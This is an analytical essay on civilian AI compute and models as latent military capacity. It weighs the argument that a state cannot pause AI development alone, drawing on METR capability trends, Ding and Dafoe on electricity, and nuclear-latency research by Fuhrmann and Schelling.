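# Civilian AI industry as latent military capacity, and whether a state would restrain its AI alone

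## Latent military capacity and how conversion is measured

Latent military capacity is civilian industry, skill and equipment that a country could turn to military use but has not. The textbook case is the American car plant. In the autumn of 1941, while the United States was still at peace, Ford was selling cars to the public, although a museum photograph from that September, The Henry Ford's *Ford Ambulance, GPWs and Other Vehicles Parked near the Rouge Plant*, shows military vehicles near an aircraft engine building at the company's main works outside Detroit. By the end of February 1942, the whole industry had stopped making cars. Workers broke the big machines out of their foundations with jackhammers and brought in others, according to *The Auto Industry Goes to War*, a short history for schoolteachers.

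The comparable plant in 2026 is the commercial data centre, a building or campus full of chips that do the computing for artificial intelligence. The largest now running is at New Carlisle, Indiana, and serves the AI company Anthropic and its supplier Amazon. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that its computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts. The city of San Diego draws about 800 on average. Epoch AI is a research group that makes such estimates from satellite pictures, permits and cooling equipment, and it expects them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about four times in five. The data centre could take on military work without being rebuilt, since the same chips can run other software, but someone would still have to write that software, test it and connect it to an army's equipment.

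How quickly and completely could a state convert its civilian AI industry to military use? If its rivals could do the same, would any state restrain its own AI development while they continued theirs?

### Compute and its owners

Compute is the processing power of the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI models. Training is the long calculation that produces a model, and inference is running the finished model for its users. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given date. Chips differ in speed, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts them in "H100-equivalents", or multiples of Nvidia's H100 chip. A million chips that are each 2.3 times as fast as an H100 count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

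A few private firms own most of this equipment. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, all American, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's use in December 2025 at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, about seventeen times as much as two years earlier. A government that wanted to convert the industry to military use would therefore have to deal with the firms that own the chips as well as the developers that rent them. It would also know less about its rivals' chips than about its own. Epoch AI's count of Chinese-owned chips, for example, leaves out smuggled ones.

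### Knorr's war potential

Klaus Knorr, a Princeton scholar, gave latent capacity its systematic treatment under an older term, war potential, which disarmament negotiators had argued over between the wars. *War Potential of Nations* (Knorr, 1956) defines the term as every relevant element of military strength except the armed forces themselves. Earlier writers' inventories had ranged from the nature of a country's frontiers to its national spirit, which gave Knorr reason to want a short list. He examined the "latent military strength of nations" under three headings: economic capacity, the will to fight, and the administrative skill of government.

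Knorr's later encyclopedia article, *Military Power Potential*, accounts for time by dividing a nation's military power at any moment into forces ready for use and the ability to produce more. The second part counts only to the extent that there is an opportunity to mobilise it. In 1939 Germany made a fifth of the combat munitions it made in 1944, so a comparison of its strength in the two years depends heavily on whether one counts existing forces or future production.

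Restraint belongs in Knorr's second category, which he came to call military motivation. A nation with large economic potential may decline to mobilise it, and a people that strongly prefers peace may still mobilise hard if provoked enough. A state that holds back its AI can have high capacity but currently low motivation, and that motivation could change much faster than anyone can build a data centre.

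John Mearsheimer later drew a related distinction in "Wealth and Power", a chapter of his book on great-power rivalry. He separates latent power from military power, and a state's total wealth from its "mobilizable wealth", the part it can spend on forces. Britain and Russia had similar national products for much of the nineteenth century, but Russian peasants consumed much of what they produced, so the state could not spend it on forces. Mearsheimer therefore measured latent power from 1816 to 1960 by iron and steel output and energy consumption. Counting chips in H100-equivalents is a similarly crude measure, but it tracks mobilizable capacity more closely than national income does.

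### The measure

Four quantities matter for conversion, meaning the turning of a civilian plant, data centre, chip or model to military use. They fit together like this:

*usable capacity after time t = standing forces + civilian industry × convertible share × fraction converted by t*

Standing forces are what the state already has, including the weapons supplied by its defence industrial base (the firms and plants that make military goods in peacetime). The convertible share is the part of civilian industry that can serve a military purpose, and it depends on the purpose. Wanek (2026) points out in *Arsenal in Transition* that in the Second World War, trucks and jeeps came mostly from converted plants, while munitions needed new ones. The fraction converted starts at zero and reaches one at the end of the conversion time, which is the time from the decision to convert until useful military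 output.

In an invented example, state A has a civilian industry of 100 units, a convertible share of 0.4 and a conversion time of 24 months. State B has 40 units, a convertible share of 0.6 and a conversion time of 6 months. Both start on the same day, and each converts at a steady rate. Their standing forces are equal, so they don't affect the comparison. A will end with 100 × 0.4 = 40 units of converted capacity and B with 40 × 0.6 = 24.

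| Months after the decision | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 | 24 |
| 12 | 20 | 24 |
| 14.4 | 24 | 24 |
| 24 | 40 | 24 |

At six months B leads A by 24 to 10, although its industry is less than half the size of A's. At 24 months A leads by 40 to 24. Which one has more capacity depends on when they are compared, so the size of an industry and the speed of its conversion have to be measured separately.

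Assuming a steady rate of conversion is a simplification. A car plant produces nothing for a while after its machines are torn out, and a data centre might do nothing useful for months and then a great deal at once. The result still holds for most uneven rates, because to be level with B at six months, A would have to convert three-fifths of its convertible industry in a quarter of its conversion time.

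A would also avoid its bad first year, and never fall behind B, if it had 14 more units of standing forces than B or started 8.4 months earlier. Warning time matters because it affects how early A can start. It is the time between the first visible sign of a rival's conversion and the moment that conversion matters in a conflict. If A sees B's preparations late, or sees them and hesitates, the crossing point comes later by as many months as A has lost.

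Factories add a complication because the weapons they make accumulate. If each unit of capacity produces one unit of weapons a month and neither side loses any, B's stockpile stays larger than A's until about month 25.5, eleven months after A overtakes B in capacity. A data centre that analyses satellite pictures builds up much less of a stockpile, so the table is a better guide for that kind of work.

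Claims about AI and war often consider only size. Ma (2026), writing in *Fortune*, reports the view of David Deptula, a retired American general, that the nation with the best data infrastructure will have a decisive advantage in the next era of warfare. That might be right, but it depends on an assumption about conversion time or the length of the war. Harrison (2026) is more careful in *What It Takes to Mobilize for War*, naming both speed and scale as the decisive variables and warning that latent capacity will not deter an adversary who expects to win before the other side has mobilised. Knorr had considered the extreme case, nuclear war. If the decisive blows fall within days, *t* is close to zero and only the standing forces count. He therefore argued that war potential loses much of its importance for all-out nuclear war but keeps it for long non-nuclear conflicts.

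The formula does not produce a single score for a country. Knorr doubted that administrative competence, motivation and economic capacity could be added together, since they share no common unit, and Harrison advises against a single index of readiness to mobilise because the weights would be arbitrary. It is safer to apply the formula to one military purpose at a time, such as processing intelligence or designing drones. Its main use is to keep an argument about one term from being mistaken for an argument about another. It estimates what a state could have by a certain date if it decided to convert, but does not cover whether it would decide to do so.

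### Spillover from growth

A different ratio has a confusingly similar name. In *The GPT Dilemma*, a paper written at OpenAI, Hickey (2024) examines how much improvements in civilian models strengthen armed forces. ("GPT" here stands for general-purpose technology.) If civilian models become *x* per cent more capable and military capability rises by *y* per cent as a result, Hickey treats *y*/*x* as a conversion rate from civilian to military capability. A value near 1 means that military capability rises by about the same percentage as civilian capability. In July 2024 he judged the ratio to be low because models were not reliable enough for many military settings, and armed forces would have to test them and retrain people before using them.

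This measures spillover from growth, while the formula above concerns the conversion of a stock, and the two can differ greatly. Before 1939, Wanek notes, no American car maker was producing military equipment. Higher car sales therefore did almost nothing for the army, and *y*/*x* was about zero even though the latent capacity was enormous. The opposite case is also possible. If an army already uses everything that a small civilian industry can offer, every improvement reaches it at once and there is nothing left to convert. So a low ratio in 2024 is poor evidence that the latent capacity was small, and better evidence that nobody had yet made much effort to use it.

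Another of Hickey's ideas, "convertibility costs", is closer to the formula. It covers everything needed to turn a civilian capability into a military one: research for the particular application, joining the model to military hardware, testing it in military conditions, and making it work with existing defence systems. It also includes the time all this takes. For AI, this work probably accounts for most of the conversion time, since the chips can stay where they are. The two measures overlap in one respect, because an army that has already adopted civilian models for some tasks has done part of the work of adopting them for others.

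### Three kinds of restraint

A state can hold back on AI through at least three policies: declining to train more capable models, to build military applications, or to expand its computing capacity. Restraint is unilateral when the state holds back without a matching commitment from its rivals, and mutual when it holds back on condition that they do the same. Breakout means abandoning a restraint, openly or in secret, to gain an advantage before others can respond. How much a state risks by holding back, and how quickly it could break out, depend on which policy it has chosen.

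A halt to training leaves the most hardware free. The chips, buildings, engineers and existing models all remain and can still be converted to military use. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. Even at OpenAI, it estimates from reported figures, only about half of the compute used in 2025 went to research and training, and the rest served users. A halt would release part of that first half for other work, so in the short run the state might have more compute to convert. But it would give up improvements in model quality. If a rival's next model can do a military task that the old ones cannot do at all, a larger stock of chips running old models may be little help.

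Restraint on military applications leaves the industry alone. Firms continue to build data centres and train better models, so latent capacity grows while the fraction converted stays at or near zero. Any later conversion takes longer, because the state has skipped the testing and integration that Hickey counts among the costs. A company can also practise this restraint, though the government may be able to override it. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to allow its AI to be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and the American defence secretary threatened to compel the company under the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over private production. LawAI, which studies law and AI, found that the legal position was complicated and depended on exactly what the government demanded. Whatever the legal answer, the model still existed and the latent capacity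 remained.

The boundaries of this second policy are blurred because much of the equipment is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. FPRI (2025), an American foreign-policy institute, observes that the Pentagon's cloud and command networks run on the same commercial power supplies and servers as private industry, and concludes that the boundary between civilian compute and military command has effectively vanished. That conclusion is too strong, because sharing servers and power lines means that one shortage or outage can hurt both sectors, not that every commercial data centre is a military one. But some of the capacity that looks latent is plainly in military service already, and should be counted with the standing forces in the formula.

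A freeze on computing capacity limits the size of the civilian industry, which the other two leave untouched. Everything already built remains available, and the state may train better models on it and build weapons software for it. The danger is that rivals may keep building. In the invented example, suppose A freezes at 100 units and B does not. Once B passes about 67 units, its converted capacity exceeds A's 40, and since B also converts faster, A is then behind at every date. If B's stock tripled each year, as OpenAI's power capacity did in 2024 and in 2025, B would get there in under six months. A whole country's stock is unlikely to grow as fast as one company's, but according to Epoch AI, the size of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

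How quickly a state could resume after such a freeze depends on what the freeze covers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists secret AI development, secret data centres and secret chip production as separate things for inspectors to look for. A state that stopped building data centres but kept making chips could stockpile the chips, and would then need only buildings and power to break out. A state that stopped both would be the slowest to resume. Microsoft's site in Wisconsin, the largest planned site that Epoch AI tracks, is already under construction and will not be complete until 2028.

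## The view that no state can hold back alone

Some of the most senior people in the American government think their country cannot afford to hold back its AI while China carries on. The case for this view runs in four steps:

1. AI is a general-purpose technology, so progress in it improves many kinds of work at once, including military work.
2. A country's military strength draws on the civilian industry behind its armed forces.
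3. A state can convert its civilian AI industry to military use quickly.
4. Therefore a state that pauses while a rival continues loses military ground, even if the rival is building no weapons.

The argument applies even if the rival isn't hostile. If its firms sell only chatbots and coding assistants, their chips and models still improve, and their government could decide at any time to use them for military work. A cautious neighbour therefore has to plan for what the rival could do, and a promise not to build AI weapons would offer little reassurance.

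The conclusion needs two more assumptions, neither of which is obvious. The rival has to keep up its pace after the leader stops, and the leader has to be unable to make up the lost ground before the loss matters in a conflict.

### Johnson and Bessent

On 15 September 2026, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, told reporters that the country could not have a moratorium on AI development because "we will lose our edge to China", with serious implications for national security (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). Two days earlier, he had warned that China "will overlap" the United States if the government begins to regulate AI development (Murphy, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, 2026).

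Johnson's position is looser than the four-step argument. He told the same reporters that AI companies should slow down if they want to. But if a pause would make the country lose its edge, it would do so whether Congress or the companies chose it, so he either objects mainly to compulsion or assumes that the companies won't stop. Reuters also reported that he favoured independent auditors and more transparency from developers, and that he expected President Trump and President Xi to "make commitments to one another". Although he rejected a transnational agency to regulate AI, his position leaves some room for mutual restraint, but not for an American moratorium.

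Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further in September, saying "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins the AI race, according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). In June he had called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI, as Seth reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026). In the September remark, Bessent in effect assumes, without arguing for it, that a state which falls behind can't recover. This assumption is crucial because a state might choose to accept a loss it could recover from.

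Bessent also makes a separate argument about bargaining. In May, during a summit in Beijing, he said that keeping the American lead was "of utmost importance" and that the lead was the reason China wanted to discuss guardrails at all, as Lawder reported for Reuters. If he is right, a state that paused alone would weaken its position in negotiating a mutual pause. He was still willing to negotiate in September, when he told Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China.

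Some people who support slowing down share this worry. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called on AI companies that month to slow their progress for safety reasons. He then told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries refused to do the same, according to Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*.

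### Electricity and the armies that lacked it

*Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) presents a theory of how civilian technology becomes military strength. Jeffrey Ding is a political scientist at George Washington University, and Allan Dafoe works at Google DeepMind. They define a general-purpose technology as one that keeps improving for a long time, spreads into a great variety of uses, and yields its full benefits only when people adapt other technologies to it. Steam engines, electricity and computers qualify, but aircraft engines have too narrow a range of uses.

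When a general-purpose technology reaches the armed forces, it leads to what Ding and Dafoe call a general-purpose military transformation. This takes decades and improves many military activities a little, rather than producing one decisive weapon. It also raises the output of weapons by making factories more productive. Armed forces gain most when they can draw on a strong civilian industry, because most of the technology's uses, and therefore most of its engineers and investment, are civilian.

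Their main example is electricity. It gave armies and navies searchlights, electrically fired guns, telephones and radio. Writers of the 1890s had instead expected electric rays to revolutionise war, and a magazine in 1911 imagined invisible currents blowing up ammunition stores by 1950. Dreadnought battleships relied on electrical communications and range finders for long-range gunnery, and British radio intelligence tracked German submarines in the First World War. Electric motors also helped factories to mass-produce, and by the Second World War American industry could build over 250,000 aircraft, more than Britain and Germany combined.

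The armed forces could not have done this alone. The US Army paid its electrician-sergeants roughly $40 a month in the years before the First World War, when civilian employers offered about $100 for similar skills. The army wired its coastal forts for direct current but eventually switched to alternating current because commercial power companies used it.

Russia's army tried much harder to create an electrical industry. It trained scientists, sponsored research and subsidised firms, and it had some early successes, such as the electric mines that damaged two British ships in the Crimean War. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and imported critical parts such as high-voltage transformers. When war cut off the imports, Russian industry couldn't replace them. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones. The Germans had access to detailed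 Russian marching orders and took 100,000 prisoners.

To check whether Russia lacked telephones simply because it was poor and badly run, Ding and Dafoe look at submarines, which came into service in the same period but had few civilian uses. Russia came much closer to Britain in submarines. It had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and one class of Russian boats sank eight merchant ships in the Baltic in 1916 and 1917, against 15 for the British boats there. The comparison is weak, since sinkings also depend on where the boats were and what sailed past them, but it makes poverty and bad management a less likely explanation.

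The case supports the claim that military strength draws on civilian industry, though Ding and Dafoe acknowledge that it is only one case. It is much weaker evidence about a pause. By their calculation, Russia did not reach Britain's 1910 level of electricity production per person until 1930. An army may well lose battles because its industry is twenty years behind, but that tells us little about an industry that stops for one year.

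The theory also counts against the claim that conversion is quick. American manufacturing did not electrify widely until the 1920s, four decades after the dynamo and the light bulb. The US Navy could have begun integrating radio in 1899 but took 15 years, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship. Ding and Dafoe expect that if AI follows electricity's timetable, counting from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its main military effects might not come until around the 2050s. They thought forecasts of ten to twenty years, common when they wrote, were far too short.

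AI may be adopted faster than electricity was. Electrifying a factory meant replacing its machinery and often its layout, whereas a new model can run on existing chips. The 2050s date is for adoption across the armed forces, so single uses could arrive much sooner, as the Russian mines did. Opposition from officers who stand to lose authority is harder to discount as a cause of delay.

Ding and Dafoe's work is a better argument against freezing the AI industry than against halting the training of frontier models. They think adapting models to military tasks depends more on a wide base of AI engineers than on star researchers or cutting-edge capabilities. A halt to training would leave most of that base in place, at least for a year or two, but a long freeze on computing capacity could shrink it, as firms took their investment and engineers elsewhere. Johnson's remarks, however, were about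 the development of AI in general.

### What a twelve-month pause would cost

A halt to training is the easier of the two to put numbers on. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, at which an AI agent should succeed half the time. As Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), it now doubles about every 3.6 months. A rival that stayed on this trend through a 12-month pause would see about 3.3 doublings:

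*growth in 12 months = 2^(12 ÷ 3.6) = 2^3.33 ≈ 10*

The best public models reach about 27 hours on METR's harder tasks. If both sides started there and the leader paused for a year, it would still be at 27 hours, or a little over three working days, while its rival would be at about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

The growth rate is less uncertain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which would put a year's growth between eightfold and thirteenfold, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR used stronger human testers on the harder tasks, a bias that could change the doubling time.

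It is unclear whether this pace will last. METR's older estimate was a doubling every seven months, or only about 3.3 times a year. The online essay *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) made up a sizeable share of compute spending. METR's figures for November 2026 show no slowdown yet.

All this assumes that the rival keeps to the trend for the world's best models, which China might not. In testimony to the US Senate, Chhabra (2025) judged that compute is the only AI resource in which China lags meaningfully, because it can't make enough AI chips at home. A rival short of chips can run fewer experiments and smaller training runs, so it would probably still progress during an American pause, but more slowly.

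It might also lose the models it learns from. Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, and Semafor's *US could sanction top Chinese AI models* (2026) reported that the American government accuses Chinese firms of doing this to American models without permission. Bessent made the accusation to Congress in September (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). Chhabra thinks distillation helps Chinese laboratories make up for their shortage of chips and stay close behind.

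This is hard to reconcile with Bessent's other claim. The more China's progress depends on copying American models, the more it should slow once there are no new ones to copy. Chinese firms could keep learning from existing models for a while, perhaps until they caught up, but then they would have to find improvements themselves. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much of their progress comes from distillation. Researchers could learn more by tracking Chinese models after American firms block distillation or hold back a release. If the models' capabilities kept doubling every few months, this reply to Bessent would fail.

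China also starts close behind the United States. Qi reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index puts the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%. Qi also quotes an analysis in which the bank JPMorgan judged that Chinese models released over the summer came close to the American frontier but that the United States still led in capability.

The calculation uses a lag in months, so the percentage gap has to be converted. A gap of 2.7% is a lag of less than three months if the leader's score rises by 1% a month, and nine months if it rises by 0.3% a month. The table below therefore covers a range of lags. It shows the rival's time horizon after the leader has paused for 12 months, as a multiple of the leader's, first for a rival on the current trend and then for one that has fallen back to the older seven-month pace.

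| Rival's lag when the pause begins | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 3.3 |
| 3 months | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 1.0 |
| 9 months | 1.8 | 0.6 |

The tenfold figure is the worst case in the table. A rival that began six months behind and progressed at the slower pace would be about level by the end of the year.

Without the pause, the leader would have ended the year almost ten times ahead of that same rival. The leader gives up a tenfold gain in every row, because that gain depends only on its own trend. The lag and the rival's pace determine whether the rival overtakes it. Johnson's fear of losing an edge is therefore well founded under almost any of these assumptions, while Bessent's fear of China winning is well founded only if the rival is both close behind and fast.

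The figure could also be too low. A METR assessment of Anthropic, which Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, found capabilities advancing roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI doing part of the research. The 3.6-month trend already includes some of this speed-up, so doubling its rate would count that part twice. But if AI keeps speeding up AI research, a trend fitted to past models will understate how far a state would fall behind by pausing. At a doubling time of 1.8 months, a year's growth would be about a hundredfold.

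### A lead in capability and a military lead

METR's trend comes largely from software tasks, and progress elsewhere may be slower, so a time horizon ten times as long does not make an army ten times as strong. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's tests of judgment. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and warned that this may not extend to other work. Judging an enemy commander's intentions is not much like programming, because feedback comes late and is often ambiguous.

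Armed forces also have to put a model to use before it gives them any advantage. If Ding and Dafoe are even roughly right about how long this takes, a better Chinese model would take years to improve China's army. This delay makes a temporary pause safer, though it does not remove the disadvantage of pausing. Suppose both countries take five years to bring a new model into general military service. A one-year pause in 2027 would then leave the leader with equipment a year out of date in 2032, but in the meantime it could resume training and adopt its new models faster than its rival. If adoption took only six months, the leader would have almost no time to recover.

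The objection is weakest for hacking, where the software task and the military task are nearly the same. Lawder reported that by May 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed major security vulnerabilities in software. An intelligence agency can benefit from a model that finds more of them without redesigning a ship or retraining a brigade, so a year's lead in AI might matter within weeks.

Two kinds of evidence would help to settle how much of a lead in AI capability becomes a military lead. The first is how long it takes, task by task, for a newly released model to come into routine use in military units. The second would come from exercises in which two similar units use the same software, one with the newest model and the other with a model a year older. If both units plan supply convoys equally well, a year's pause is little disadvantage in logistics. If only the unit with the newest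 model can break into the opposing side's network, the same pause could be a serious disadvantage in cyber operations.

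## The view that a state can afford to hold back

Two arguments support the view that a state can safely hold back its AI alone. The first is that leads in AI are short and take a while to become military strength, so a restrained state could respond before it was in danger. The second is that a state that pauses keeps its chips, engineers and models, and can start again if a rival threatens it. The first argument comes from recent writing on AI, while the second goes back to proposals for nuclear disarmament in the 1980s.

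### How long a lead lasts

In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the American law professors Arbel and Tokson object to the word "race" because military competition in AI, unlike the race to the Moon, has no finish line. A country that gets ahead has to keep competing unless it uses its lead to conquer its rival, wreck the rival's ability to do AI research, or frighten the rival into permanent submission.

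Their evidence that leads are short comes mostly from copying. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering). OpenAI kept its methods secret, but competitors could see from the release that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. In 2017 Google, then the leader, published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. Anthropic has reported that three Chinese companies used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill its models, which means training other models on their outputs.

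In each of these cases the leader had released a paper or a product. A paused state would be relying on its rival to keep doing so, and a government converting its AI industry to military use would have good reason to keep its best models secret. Arbel and Tokson expect spies to obtain what the rival stops releasing, since private data centres are easier to infiltrate than classified government sites. That may be right, but it is a prediction. The record, including the four months between o1 and R1, shows that leads in commercial models are short, though it is weaker evidence about secret ones.

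Arbel and Tokson also name two technologies in which leads have lasted for decades: stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on chips. Those leads depend on factories, capital and manufacturing know-how, which are much harder to copy than an algorithm. A state that halts training therefore falls behind in methods and models, which it could probably copy fairly quickly, while a state that freezes its computing capacity falls behind in chips, buildings and power supply, which it would have to build. Arbel and Tokson are not asking for either policy. They think an American lead is worth having and want the government to weigh costs and benefits as it does for drugs or cars.

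A lead might last longer if AI systems took over the work of improving AI, known as recursive self-improvement. Arbel and Tokson doubt that this would lead to runaway growth, because technologies usually show diminishing returns and because hardware and electricity would run short. If both sides' capabilities double every 3.6 months, METR's current estimate for time horizons, a state that starts six months late stays six months behind, at a little under a third of the leader's level. The gap closes if growth slows as systems improve, and widens if each improvement speeds up the next. METR's assessment that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research makes a widening gap harder to dismiss, although a twofold speed-up is still far from runaway growth.

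### Decisive strategic advantage

Bessent's remark that there is "no day after tomorrow" if China wins corresponds to the idea of a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined this in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a lead, in technology and other things, big enough for its holder to dominate the world completely. If a rival could get one, a restrained state would have no second chance, and neither argument for restraint would be much use.

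Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, separates two claims that are often made together: that some possible AI would give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage, and that the United States could build such an AI soon enough to justify a huge national effort. Mateusz concentrates on the second and doubts it, partly because being much stronger than an opponent is often not enough. The United States was far stronger than its enemies in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but didn't get the political results it wanted, and its advantage over China is much smaller. Arbel and Tokson add that many of China's nuclear systems are not networked, so an AI-directed attack would have trouble disabling them.

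The three wars are good evidence that a powerful state can fail to impose its will, but they don't suggest that the weaker side has nothing to fear, since American forces overthrew the governments in Kabul and Baghdad within weeks. Mateusz allows for an advantage that falls short of world domination but greatly improves a country's chances of winning a war. A state that held back its AI could keep its independence and nuclear weapons and still lose an ally or a disputed island.

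The doubts about decisive strategic advantage are therefore a reply to Bessent, but they don't show that a state would lose little by falling behind. They are also less reassuring for a country without nuclear weapons, which can't count on a nuclear deterrent to limit its losses.

### Weaponless deterrence

Jonathan Schell, an American advocate of disarmament, made an earlier version of the insurance argument in *The Abolition* (1984). He proposed that the nuclear powers dismantle their warheads but keep the ability to rebuild them. Schell expected this to reduce the danger of an accidental launch while still deterring aggressors, who would know that their victims could rearm and retaliate. As Fuhrmann (2024) recounts in *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, Schell compared the world's leaders to chess players who have learned to end the game four moves before checkmate instead of two.

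Other writers called the idea "virtual nuclear arsenals". Michael Mazarr, who developed it in a 1997 book, thought it had enormous potential but admitted that nobody had yet worked it out well enough to make a final case for it. Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of international relations, thought states would hurry to rearm for fear that someone else would do so first. The British strategist Michael Quinlan thought it imprudent to count on every leader being wise enough to foresee a weapon that doesn't exist yet, as Schell's scheme requires.

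A state that paused AI development would give up less than under Schell's proposal for nuclear disarmament, because it wouldn't have to dismantle anything. But the capability it kept would lose its value as insurance faster. A bomb rebuilt to the 1945 design would still destroy a city, whereas a model from before the pause might be useless against an opponent whose model was a year newer.

### What latent capacity has done for states

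Matthew Fuhrmann, a political scientist at Texas A&M University, moved the debate from Schell's imagined world to the real one, in which a few states have the bomb and many more could build it. His book *Influence without Arms* (2024) describes three ways a state that could build the bomb might deter an attacker. It can threaten to build one, threaten to build one and use it, or let others suspect that it already has one. In 1977 the Yugoslav general Ivan Kukoč warned that his country would arm itself with nuclear weapons if anyone attacked it, and said that whether it did so depended "least of all on Yugoslavia".

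The main difficulty is the delay before a bomb could be built. An attacker may not think far enough ahead to consider a future bomb, may care less about later harm than immediate gain, or may expect to win before the bomb is ready. Germany and the Soviet Union conquered Poland in 1939 in little more than a month, and no country without a bomb today could build one that quickly. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq began a crash programme to build a weapon by April 1991. The American commanders worried about it, but they attacked anyway and had won by the end of February.

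Fuhrmann therefore expects latent capacity to help only under certain conditions. Other states must know that the country can enrich uranium or separate plutonium, which is the hardest step towards a bomb. Countries have needed about ten years on average to make significant amounts of bomb material, and of the eighteen that tried to enrich uranium with centrifuges, only seven succeeded. The stakes must also be high enough for the threat to be believable. Finally, a state that threatens only to build a bomb must persuade others that it won't build one if they leave it alone, because otherwise they gain nothing by doing so.

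Fuhrmann's results broadly fit this. He compared countries that had built facilities for refining uranium with those that developed nuclear weapons between 1939 and 2012. According to *Influence Without Arms*, a summary of his talk by the research company NSI, the adversaries of latent states with restrained programmes were more likely to adopt policies that suited those states. Countries actively seeking the bomb often met entrenched opposition and risked a preventive strike.

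A state that chooses restraint may already have fewer enemies, which would make restraint look more useful than it is. Fuhrmann's chapter *Reaping Rewards* (2024) tries to address this with research designs meant to isolate cause and effect. It tests how gaining the ability to make bomb material affects fatal military disputes, international crises, foreign policy preferences and American troop deployments. His theory predicts small and inconsistent benefits, so even a favourable result would support only a modest policy.

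Other researchers are more pessimistic. Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark concluded that nuclear latency "by itself provides few security benefits". A cross-national study described by the Rising Powers Initiative found that the closer a state came to acquiring nuclear weapons, the more likely others were to attack it, especially over territory. Once it had them, the risk fell sharply, though not below the risk for states that never tried. These findings conflict with Fuhrmann's less than they seem to. The cross-national study's finding concerns states moving toward a bomb, which he also expects to be in danger, and an average over all latent states could hide a benefit that only restrained states get.

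Latent AI capacity will probably be a weak deterrent for most purposes. Nuclear latency deters because the eventual punishment is terrible, so even a delayed and unlikely response can make an attacker hesitate. The prospect that a paused state might have better drone software in nine months is much less frightening. Latent AI capacity could still work as insurance, because insurance only has to let the state recover in time, even if it doesn't deter the rival.

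Fuhrmann compares Belgium and Argentina, which in the early 1980s could probably have built a nuclear bomb in about the same time. Belgium had closed its reprocessing plant in 1974, and only Argentina had an active programme to produce bomb material. Only Argentina worried other governments. If the same is true of AI, a state that wants others to take its latent capacity seriously should keep its data centres running on civilian work. It could do that while halting training, but a long freeze on computing capacity might make it look more like Belgium every year.

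### Schelling's race to rearm

The economist Thomas Schelling saw a problem with this kind of insurance two decades before Schell's book. In "The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament", a 1962 *Foreign Affairs* article that Fuhrmann quotes, he warned that even a country without complex weapons might start a war for fear that "delay would allow an enemy to strike or mobilize first".

He took this further in *Arms and Influence* (1966), which Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation* (2026) quotes at length. If neither side has nuclear weapons, the side that believes it can rebuild them first will expect to dominate the other, even if its lead is only a few days. Each would then try to protect its own nuclear facilities and destroy the other's, perhaps starting with saboteurs or conventional explosives. A country could win the war just by rearming first.

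Schelling thought disarmament could be stable, but only where a head start is worth little. In September 1939 the United States had almost none of the munitions it would later have, but distance gave it time to arm, so its lack of weapons slowed its entry into the Second World War without preventing it. Schelling also imagined the Europe of 1914 as a set of islands, each separated from its worst enemy by a hundred miles of rough water. The defender would have had the advantage, and mobilising a few days early would have gained an attacker very little. On the real continent, railways could carry an army to the frontier in days, so every government was afraid of mobilising late.

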